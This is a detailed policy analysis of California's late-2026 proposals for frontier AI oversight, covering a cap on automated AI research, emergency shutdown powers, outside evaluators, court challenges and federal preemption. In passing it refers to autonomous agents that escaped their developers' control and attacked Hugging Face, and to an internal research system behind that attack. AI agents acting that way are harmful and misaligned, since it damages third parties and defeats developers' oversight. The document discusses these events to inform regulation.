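A cap on the share would also allow more automated research as a company grew. If the company in the example expanded to 300,000 chips, a 10% cap would allow 30,000 for automated research, the same number it used before the cap. Companies with many customers would have an advantage because the chips that serve those customers increase the total, while a small laboratory with no products could face a much tighter limit. Lawmakers could prevent some of this by also capping the absolute amount of computing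 power, though they would need to revise that number regularly as chips and methods improved.

### A cap now, or a cap in reserve

The agency's report states, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The agency would hold the authority in reserve until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session, a campaign that wants an immediate cap, quotes the report's line on its web page *Newsom*. The campaign argues that technology moves faster than government, so it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear.

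One argument for waiting is that the evidence is unsettled. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop at which experts disagreed about how far AI research could be automated. The attack on Hugging Face has since made the risks of autonomous agents more concrete, but it did not show how much faster AI would improve if it did its own research.

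In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also favour preparing before restricting. They think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation but less evidence of how dangerous it would be. They want the government to define risk thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, companies would have a reason to move resources away from the riskiest work and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, and worry that governments would regulate badly.

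Timing is the main weakness of this approach. By Fist and colleagues' own figures, AI's software development capabilities double every seven months and its cybersecurity capabilities every five. Wiblin thinks that once AI does nearly all the work of building its successors, progress might be two to 20 times as fast as it is now. At ten times today's speed, AI would advance as much in the three months between quarterly reports as it now does in two and a half years.

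Kokotajlo's forecast is less urgent than Wiblin's, but it still leaves little time. He puts the chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. If the monthly chance were constant from his testimony onwards, the total would reach about 20% by the end of June 2027 and about a third by January 2028, when an ordinary bill from the 2027 regular session would take effect. He did not give those intermediate figures, and they would be lower if the monthly chance rises over time, as it may well do, but they are still high enough to make a slow response risky.

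The agency's own proposals could be slow. If a law took effect in late March 2027, the first full quarter would run from April to June, and companies would file their reports in July at the earliest. Officials would then have to study them, decide that the risk was material and choose a cap. The companies might sue. This could easily last into autumn, after the summer when Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible.

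An immediate cap would be hard to set well because the state does not yet know how much automated research each company does. A 10% limit might stop most of it at one company and have no effect at another. If the limit were badly wrong, companies would have a good argument for loosening it, and lawmakers might be less willing to trust the next one.

The campaign makes a stronger case that delay is dangerous than that a full cap is needed at once. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by writing thresholds into the law, with a cap applying automatically to any company that crossed a threshold unless the state decided otherwise. They could also freeze automated research at its current level while officials gathered evidence, which would burden companies less than a deep cut. Both options need a starting measurement, so a bill meant to work in 2027 would have to require the first report on the day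 it took effect, not at the end of a quarter.

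## Who opposes such a law, and could the courts or Washington stop it?

Anthropic and OpenAI support much of the November plan. Both want outside evaluators and wider incident reporting, and accept that developers need ways to stop a dangerous system. They disagree with the state mainly about who can order a system stopped and how quickly.

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote to Newsom in October, answering the questions in his September order before the agency had published its proposals. iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes both letters. In its 15 October letter, Anthropic asked for independent evaluators with access to the most capable models and to the developer's internal information. A shared state-run fund would pay them, so no evaluator would depend on fees from the company it was checking.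 Developers would also publish risk reports at least every six months, covering any internal models much more capable than their public ones.

In its letter of 20 October, OpenAI separated technical evaluation from auditing. An auditor would check every year whether a company had followed the law and its own published rules. Technical evaluators would examine the evidence for a model's safety when serious risks arose during training, testing or internal use. Such evaluation would be weaker than the continuing scrutiny the agency wants, because somebody would have to recognise a serious risk before the evaluators got involved. Before the July attack, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but missed their significance.

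OpenAI supported outside checks before the letter. In September it backed four California bills, including those on independent safety assessments and auditor standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

### Who gets to stop a model

Anthropic told Newsom that officials should be able to seek a court order against any model that a review had found seriously dangerous, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, a Reuters report. Under Anthropic's proposal, the attorney general could ask the court to suspend the model's release, internal use or further development. Under the agency's plan, by contrast, a shutdown order would take effect before a judge had seen it.

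The company may have a particular reason to prefer courts. In June the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered it to immediately restrict foreign access to two of its models, and later lifted the order.

Accounts of Anthropic's letter differ on kill switches. Reuters reported that the company opposes requiring developers to build switches that shut down a whole model, and would rather disable one agent or cut off one customer. iXBT describes a "circuit breaker" that could work at any level, up to the whole model. Both could be right if Anthropic accepts a full shutdown as a last resort but doesn't want the law to treat it as the standard response. Its argument that narrower measures work better makes sense for misuse by a single customer, but is less convincing for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which many agents worked together.

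OpenAI wants the law to require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. It dislikes the term "kill switch" because no single button works for every system. Depending on the danger, a developer might need to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut its access to tools or the internet, or suspend a service. OpenAI also wants the law to divide these duties among developers, computing providers and businesses that use the models, according to what each controls. Dividing them this way would help with stopping copies of a model running on somebody else's servers, a problem the state's plan leaves open.

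According to iXBT, neither company offered the state a standing power to cap automated AI research. Anthropic came closer, since its proposal would let a court suspend work on an individual model, but only after an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophe. A cap could limit a company's research before any particular model looked dangerous.

Anthropic's response to the finished report was friendly but narrow. Tino Cuéllar, one of the academics Newsom recruited after the 2024 veto, is now the company's chief global affairs officer. He told CalMatters that Anthropic was encouraged to see the report move the conversation forward on issues such as independent evaluation, according to Johnson. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the heads of both companies again called for tighter rules on 30 November, each pointing to their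 company's recent decision to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. A company that pauses voluntarily may still object to giving officials the power to order a pause.

Google and Meta have agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supports independent auditors. These positions do not imply support for a state shutdown order or a cap on research.

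### The case against a California law

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, made the sharpest attack on the companies' position in September. He argued that nothing stopped the laboratories from slowing down by themselves, and that demanding their preferred rules first would "look like blackmail". Other critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to hinder competitors. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares and had an interest in looking like cautious market leaders.

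Sacks overlooks the disadvantage to a company of slowing down alone, which a rule binding every large developer would reduce. The suspicion about motives is a better reason to examine a bill's details than to reject it. A rule that only the richest companies could afford to follow would protect them from challengers. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold limits that danger, but a fast-growing rival could cross it while still far smaller than OpenAI.

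**Conflicting state rules.** In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making anyone safer, and asked California to align its rules with national and international standards. Some differences between states are easy to manage. A company that met California's proposed 48-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident would also meet the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act. Evaluations could cause more trouble, because a company might have to pay for nearly the same test twice if two states defined loss of control differently or refused to accept each other's evaluators.

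As a remedy, OpenAI suggested in its October letter that California develop common evaluation standards with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The state's plan to refer to outside standards is a step towards this. But California can't align its law with a binding national standard until Congress passes one.

**Lost investment** is the objection most likely to worry a governor, because the state budget now depends on AI. Technology companies threatened to leave California over AI bills in 2025, and activists believe the threats worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025). Newsom vetoed a bill on companion chatbots for children that year after a campaign by groups including TechNet, a technology trade association. TechNet's California director, Robert Boykin, argued that the state could "strike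 a better balance" between protecting consumers and allowing responsible growth. Opponents could make the same argument against a research cap, although it is a different kind of rule.

Wiblin replies that companies can't move all their researchers out of California within months, and that the state can, within limits, regulate any company that does business there. Moving the headquarters would therefore achieve little. His reply is more convincing for 2027 than for 2035, because existing laboratories are unlikely to leave quickly, but over several years they could open new offices elsewhere, and founders could start their companies in other states.

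**One objection is that the state lacks expertise.** Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. A state official who misunderstood a test result could stop a safe model or leave a dangerous one running. Independent evaluators could fill some of this gap if there were enough of them. OpenAI's record also weakens the objection, because the company had far more expertise than any state agency and its monitoring still did not raise the alarm until the attack on Hugging Face was over.

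A lack of expertise among California's officials is a bigger concern for the shutdown power than for collecting reports. Officials could take weeks to study a quarterly report on computing power, but they might have only hours to decide on a shutdown.

### Could a company be forced to describe its own risks?

Opponents who lose in the Legislature can sue. Even a suit that eventually fails could delay the law, because a judge who thinks the suit is likely to succeed can suspend the law while the case continues. A six-month delay would be serious for a law meant to work by the summer of 2027. Wiblin thinks the most likely challenges would involve free speech, due process, and California's power to regulate beyond its borders.

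The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, set an easier test. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

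California has lost several cases in which it relied on the easier test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled against a law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state services, including abortion. Becerra, now the governor-elect, defended that law as attorney general. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. It also objected to a rule that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content.

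The requirement to publish risk assessments is the part of the AI plan most open to legal challenge. A developer might argue that the chance of its model escaping human control is a controversial matter of opinion. The state could answer that the social media cases concerned views about other people's speech, whereas AI risk reports concern what a company's own product might do. That answer seems good for cyberattacks but weaker for broad questions about the future of AI. Incident reports and figures on computing power look much safer from challenge because they are factual.

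Lawmakers could reduce the First Amendment risk by requiring companies to disclose which tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they used, without requiring them to endorse a prediction of catastrophe. Keeping the reports confidential would help protect trade secrets but wouldn't remove the free speech problem, because the court in the children's case applied the First Amendment to assessments that were also confidential.

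A company might also argue that a model's output is speech and that shutting the model down is therefore censorship. California would have a better defence if the law applied to dangerous conduct, such as breaking into computers, and gave officials no power to act against a model over answers they disliked.

### Computers in other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly obstruct that trade. The leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their methods were outside California. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge and held that large effects outside a state do not automatically make its law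 invalid.

Courts still almost always strike down a state law that favours local businesses over outside competitors. They can also strike down a neutral law under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. California's AI rules would treat a developer from Texas like one from San Francisco, so the burden test would probably matter more.

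The research cap is the proposal most vulnerable to a court challenge, because a company can run its experiments in data centres outside California. The pork law applied to meat sold in California, but automated research may never lead to a product sold there. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California rule that required royalties on art sales in other states if the seller lived in California. An AI company could argue that California can't regulate its computers in Tennessee just because its headquarters are in San Francisco.

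The company's position would be weaker if staff in San Francisco designed and directed the experiments, because part of the regulated conduct would happen in California. Lawmakers could write that connection into the law. They could also apply the cap to any developer that offers frontier models to Californians, though the link between a public product and a separate internal research project would be easier to challenge.

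Covering only computers in California would be safest legally but would achieve very little. If a company had 10,000 of its 100,000 chips in the state, the cap would not cover the other 90%, and the company could move its California work there. Limiting the law to models released in California would also leave out the internal research system mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A sensible bill would make the cap severable, so that the rest of the law would survive if a court struck the cap down.

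### A shutdown before a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to object beforehand. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person or company stands to lose, the risk that officials make a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and what the government needs.

All of these would matter in a dispute over a shutdown order. A company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $27 million for each day it was offline, and officials under pressure could easily misjudge a new technology. The state's best argument would be that it needed to stop an attack already under way.

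Courts have accepted immediate orders in comparable emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors stop work at a mine at once if it endangered the public. The law defined the danger and let mine owners challenge the order promptly. But in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court held that New York violated due process by suspending a racehorse trainer without guaranteeing him a prompt hearing afterwards.

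The state's shutdown proposal therefore looks defensible if it stays close to the mining law. Lawmakers could limit it to imminent dangers, require officials to give written reasons, and make each order expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. A mistaken order would then cost the company in the example about $82 million in revenue, far less than the $1 billion of damage in SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. An order that lasted indefinitely or rested on a vague "serious risk" would be much harder to defend.

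Anthropic's approach of going to court first would largely avoid this challenge. It would be slower, although judges can grant temporary orders quickly in an emergency. A law could let the state issue immediate orders for attacks under way and rely on court orders for everything else.

### Can the president override the state?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution's supremacy clause, but a president can't create such a law alone. Congress has to pass it or authorize a federal agency to make rules that override state law. Congress has shown little support for a broad override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

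Trump tried another route that December with an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It directed the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them (Gibson Dunn, 2025), and it threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Newsom's office replied with *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025). According to KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*, Bonta thought it was too early to sue over the order because California does not sue until the federal government acts.

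The task force can sue, but to win it has to show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute or a valid federal regulation. Citing the president's policy isn't enough. Its most obvious argument against the November proposals would be the one about interstate trade, which would have the same strengths and weaknesses as in a company's lawsuit.

Federal use of AI is a separate problem for the shutdown power. States generally can't control the federal government's own operations, and in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's attempt to stop a contractor from running immigration detention centres. If California ordered the shutdown of a model that the Pentagon was using, Washington would have a strong case against the order. Lawmakers could avoid much of this conflict by exempting copies that run for federal agencies, though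 those copies of a dangerous model might then keep running.

### What the White House accord covers

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

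The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't override California law or create a legal duty to hire an auditor. A company that broke a public promise could still face a claim that it had misled people, much like Bonta's claim against OpenAI. But a court would have to find deception, and the company could avoid such a claim by openly withdrawing from the accord.

Hiring an auditor under the accord would not substitute for California's plan either, because the auditor would not need a state licence and would not have to report its findings to the state. It also would not let the state stop a model or limit automated research. The accord could still make a California law harder to pass, because opponents can now argue that the companies have already accepted outside checks.

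### The bills in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none of them would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would demand:

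- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

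An earlier House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). None of these proposals is law.

Newsom presented his plan in Washington on 18 November as "a template" for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). He asked Congress and Trump to adopt it or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", Newsroom America reported.

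A final federal bill could look quite different from the current ones, because supporters may have to trade away some state powers to get it passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, criticises a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Mowshowitz did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Nathan Calvin, another critic cited in the post, thought the wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models.

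Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that any federal override of state law should be narrow and made in exchange for stronger national policy. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to clarify that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't constrain regulation.

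Cimino's version could still override part of California's plan. He favours common federal standards for incident reporting and public disclosure of safety tests. If Congress set a reporting deadline longer than 48 hours and barred stricter state rules, California would lose its 48-hour deadline.

Wiblin hears from contacts in Washington that an override is "basically off the table" before the new Congress meets in January. He expects it to remain difficult afterwards because voters are so hostile to AI. Republicans are also divided. Florida's governor kept calling for state AI regulation after Trump's 2025 order. In the near term, a court order suspending part of California's law looks like a greater threat than an act of Congress.

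## Why had no special session been called by early December, and what falls to his successor?

In early December 2026, lawmakers had not voted on any of the November proposals, so opponents had nothing new to challenge in court. Newsom had been talking about a special session for 11 weeks without calling one. If one happens, Xavier Becerra, who replaces him on 4 January, is now more likely than Newsom to call it.

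### How the idea slipped from September to December

In September Newsom sounded as if he meant to move quickly. He told Politico he was looking at what he could do in the next "days, weeks, and months", according to California Political Review. Two days later he gave his agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, and CalMatters noted that their advice could form the basis of a special session. On 30 September he was still leaving that possibility open, but he did not call a session in October.

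Newsom released the report on 18 November, and some groups immediately pressed him to call lawmakers back. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, urged him to call a special session or use existing powers because frontier AI "is not waiting on the legislative calendar" (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026). The campaign AI Special Session asked Californians to phone their officials.

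At the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November, Newsom said of a session, "I would love to do it. But I need to have partners." He added that he had draft proposals and could move "at a moment's notice", according to a CalMatters article reprinted by California Political Review. The article called the idea a long shot. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass the bills within 30 days, or by about 23 December. Newsom expected the next administration to finish the job if he could not, but "five, six months later", according to KALW, which would mean late May or June 2027.

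By 1 December Newsom was talking mainly about the executive order he planned for the following week, though he still considered a special session the ideal route. Wolffe reported that Becerra was now the more likely governor to call one, but it is unclear from her wording whether this was Newsom's judgement or hers. Newsom said of his agencies, "I'm getting their act together so we can get ahead of things," according to CalMatters. As of 5 December, he had not called a session.

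### A Legislature between terms

By early December, the legislative calendar left little time for a special session. California's Legislature works in two-year terms, and the last one ended on 30 November, 12 days after Newsom released the report. The lobbyist Chris Micheli told KALW that every unfinished bill expired with it. The new Legislature meets at noon on Monday 7 December for an organising session of about 90 minutes to two hours, then goes into recess until 4 January. Newsom would have to call a special session and hope both houses agreed to convene it in early December, which Micheli thought unlikely.

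Newsom therefore had much less usable time than 30 days. The first week, which included Thanksgiving, fell at the end of the outgoing Legislature's term. No Legislature could sit from 1 to 6 December. That left 16 days between the organising session and 23 December. Lawmakers could fit in the compulsory readings and the 72-hour public notice of a bill's final text, but they would have little time to negotiate that text.

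Newsom could have called the outgoing Legislature back in the autumn. If it had passed an ordinary bill in a special session ending on 30 November, the law would have taken effect on 1 March 2027. But all 80 Assembly seats and half the Senate's were on the ballot on 3 November, so leaders would have had to bring candidates back to Sacramento in the middle of their campaigns.

### What the legislative leaders have said

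Newsom apparently needed Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas and Senate leader Monique Limón as partners. "You know their attitudes at this point," he told the Press Club. Three days later, Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that legislative leaders had not publicly committed to a session.

A leader's lack of commitment isn't necessarily a refusal, and there is some evidence that Rivas wants to act on AI. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Rivas says safety rules will be a top priority when lawmakers return. This account is second-hand, and Rivas could easily hold that view and still prefer to pass the rules in the regular session. The public evidence about Limón is little more than a hint from Newsom, who had an interest in making the decision look like someone else's.

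The hint is also hard to interpret because Newsom wanted the session to cover wildfire liability as well as AI. He had tried and failed to get a wildfire deal through the Legislature at the end of August. *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped* (Miller, 2026) described him as a lame-duck governor whose habit of making last-minute demands had stopped working. Newsom said he had enough votes in the Assembly but was one or two short in the Senate, and the deal required concessions from insurers, utilities and trial lawyers.

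The "attitudes" he mentioned may therefore have been mostly about wildfires. *Newsom eager for wildfire deal* (Leathley, 2026), an account of the same Press Club event, describes the possibility that lawmakers might not be ready as an obstacle to that deal. AI bills had recently met less resistance, and the Senate gave SB 813 its final approval with no votes against. Newsom could have separated the two subjects by limiting his proclamation to AI, though senators who owed him nothing might still have objected to returning in December.

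The clearest public sign of lawmakers' intentions came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who wrote AB 1405, the law on AI auditors. On 27 October she chaired an Assembly hearing on how SB 53 was working, where members questioned AI executives about agents their companies had lost control of. She promised that Democrats would put forward a comprehensive package of bills "as soon as we are back in session" (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). That sounds like a plan to legislate on the usual calendar rather than hostility to new AI rules.

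### Reluctant leaders, a late start or a useful headline?

Newsom says he lacked partners. The Senate's refusal to convene in 2024 and the failed wildfire deal make this believable. He could have called a session without partners, as he did in 2024, but this time he had only six weeks left. He told the Press Club that he wanted "something that actually would produce a result", according to Focal News.

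Leaders also had less reason to help him once Becerra endorsed most of the plan. They could expect the next governor to sign similar bills, and might prefer to negotiate with someone they would work with for at least four years. They would lose little by waiting unless they believed, as Wiblin does, that a few months could decide whether the rules arrived in time.

Newsom's timetable made all of this worse. He had 108 days left in office when he signed the September order, and he gave his agencies 59 of them to write their advice. That left 49 days, including Thanksgiving and Christmas, for drafting, negotiation, votes and signature. He could have set a shorter deadline by asking for the rule on incident reporting first and leaving emergency shutdown and automated AI research for later.

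There were good reasons to take longer, though. Anthropic and OpenAI did not answer Newsom's questions until the second half of October, and the Assembly held its hearing a week after OpenAI's letter. A session in September would have had no expert proposals to work from. After that, drafting doesn't seem to have been the main cause of delay, because Newsom said he had legislation ready only five days after releasing the report.

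A more cynical explanation is that Newsom gained from talking about a session whether or not he called one. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint from Axios, described prominent Democrats competing over AI in the week of his September order. Kamala Harris had called for slowing down advanced AI, and Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois was promoting his state's law. By suggesting a session, Newsom could join that competition without risking a public defeat in the Legislature.

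This probably explains some of the publicity, but it is a weak explanation for the lack of a session. A signed law would have helped a presidential candidate far more than a suggestion. Jay Shooster, who runs the advocacy group Citizen Safe AI, wrote that Newsom could become one of the most important people in history if he got the recommendations enacted, and Newsom's office republished the remark. Having bills drafted would also have been an odd use of his staff's time if he only wanted headlines.

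The late start was probably the main reason no special session had been called. By the time Newsom had a specific proposal, he had to persuade either the leaders of a Legislature whose term was about to end or members who had not yet taken their seats. In September he might have had time to overcome their reluctance, but by late November he did not. This assessment would change if Rivas or Limón said publicly that they had offered him a session on AI alone and he had declined.

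### What Becerra has promised

In November, Becerra called the report a "starting point that I will build on". He said that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet its strongest, and added, "That begins to change in January." He promised to work quickly with the Legislature on safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

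Becerra committed to starting in January but gave no date for finishing. He did not say he would call a special session or seek an urgency statute. His spokesperson, Jonathan Underland, did not immediately respond when Wolffe asked for comment on 1 December.

Becerra also left out the proposed power to cap automated AI research, although Governor of California had listed it among the report's four main features. Wiblin noticed the omission, and the cap is the part he would least like to lose. Becerra's statement also omitted the quarterly reports on computing power, so it did not commit him to measuring or limiting automated research.

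Despite the omission, Becerra left room for a cap later, adding that he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". But much of that evidence would have to come from the quarterly reports. If lawmakers dropped both measures, a future governor who wanted a cap would first need a new law to find out how much automated research was going on. AVERI, by contrast, thinks monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement should be the first priority for independent verification organizations.

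### The bills expected from 7 December

Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but he did not name them. A week earlier he had said his own administration had drafted legislation. These may be the same texts, since a governor needs a legislator to introduce a bill.

Wolffe pointed to two Democratic senators, Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney, who had announced proposals. None of the proposals could be a pending bill on 5 December, because the old Legislature had expired and the new one had not met.

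| Proposal | Content | Status on 5 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act | Major developers must devote a set share of their research to safety, publish what they invest and undergo independent verification | Announced in October |
| McNerney's bill | Safety standards and compulsory safety evaluations | Promised after the November report |
| Other drafts Newsom mentioned | Based on the November recommendations | Newsom has not named the authors |
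| Bauer-Kahan's package | "Comprehensive" protection against risks from frontier models | Promised in October |

KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes **Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act**, while Wolffe refers to a first-of-its-kind bill on the "pacing" of AI development. They are probably the same proposal, because Wolffe's article links to an announcement Becker made on 20 October, a week before KALW's report. Becker compared AI to an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing and asked whether people would want to board it.

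If the two are the same, "pacing" overstates what the bill would do, because a company could comply without slowing down. The bill would set a minimum for safety research, whereas the agency's proposed cap would set a maximum for automated research. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, including $500 million on safety, and the law requires 20% to go to safety. The company could move $1.5 billion from other research into safety, which would slow its progress. Or it could keep all its existing research and add about $1.9 billion in safety spending, bringing safety to roughly $2.4 billion out of a total of about $11.9 billion.

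Richer companies could afford the second option more easily. The result would also depend on what counted as safety research, and a cap would have a similar problem of definition. Extra safety research would still be valuable even if it did not slow anything down.

Becker announced his bill four weeks before the report came out, so he could not have based the original version on it. He may have revised it since. If he has not, he may not be one of the four lawmakers Newsom had in mind.

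**Sen. Jerry McNerney's bill** is closer to the report. When Newsom signed SB 813, McNerney's voluntary auditing law, the senator's office described it as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's earlier expert panel. The new bill would make safety evaluations compulsory and add standards for evaluators to test against. It would cover two of Becerra's four priorities, leaving incident reporting and emergency shutdown for other bills or later amendments.

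Compulsory evaluations still could not begin until the Government Operations Agency had approved some evaluators under SB 813. Lawmakers could make the safety standards apply immediately and set a later start date for evaluations.

Bauer-Kahan may be another of Newsom's four, given her promise in October and her work on AB 1405, but neither she nor Newsom has confirmed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, will not be available. He won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there, according to Johnson. California's Legislature is losing its most experienced writer of AI safety laws as it takes up the most ambitious one.

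Whoever carries the bills will have to settle questions that the report left open. One, noted by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, is who chooses and pays the evaluators. Another is which companies the rules cover. Because SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue, a laboratory that spends billions on research but has almost no sales can avoid them. AVERI endorsed covering companies that invest heavily in AI research, regardless of revenue, but lawmakers would need to set the spending threshold.

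### When to act, and with what money

Becerra will have more influence over the calendar than Newsom had. Micheli told KALW that he expected legislative leaders to defer to the new governor on timing. They would probably try to accommodate Becerra if he wanted quick action; otherwise, the bills would follow the usual schedule through the year.

Becerra's choice could shift the date a law takes effect by almost a year. In the table, work on a bill starts on 4 January, and Becerra signs it either 44 or 118 days later. The shorter period is the time from call to signature in Newsom's fastest special session, and the longer one matches the 2023 law on oil company profits. Any special session adjourns on the day Becerra signs the bill.

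| Route | Signed on 17 February 2027 | Signed on 2 May 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency statute, in either kind of session | 17 February 2027 | 2 May 2027 |
| Ordinary bill in a special session | 19 May 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Ordinary bill in the regular session | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |

Wiblin wants limits on recursive self-improvement in place within three to six months, or nine at the most. Nine months from the start of December is around 1 September 2027. An urgency statute would meet that deadline, and so would a special session, even if it moved as slowly as the one on oil. An ordinary bill in the regular session would miss it by four months, however quickly Becerra signed it.

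Becerra could try for an urgency statute first and call a special session if he couldn't win two-thirds of both houses, although failed negotiations would use up some of the time he was trying to save.

Public opinion gives the new governor some reason to hurry. Even before the summer's attacks, Wiblin reports, about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing of advanced AI. But he will have many other priorities, including wildfire liability.

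Funding may matter as much as the effective date. The state would need people to write standards, license evaluators, read their findings and respond to incident reports within hours. Wiblin argues that the coming budget has to pay for this and that hiring should start as soon as possible. California's constitution requires the governor to propose a budget by 10 January, six days after Becerra takes office, so Newsom's officials will presumably have prepared most of it. Including money for AI oversight in that draft would be one of the more useful things Newsom could still do.

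The state's fiscal year begins on 1 July. If Becerra signed an urgency statute in February, the agencies might wait more than four months for new staff unless lawmakers included funding in the bill. Companies would already have to file reports with the state during that time, but the agencies might have too few people to read them.

Becerra also has to decide how to pay for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. He supported funding it during his campaign, according to Johnson. The report's suggested surcharge depends on developers paying fees for their evaluations. If he preferred Anthropic's idea of a shared state-run fund, he would have to decide what developers contribute and whether CalCompute gets a share.
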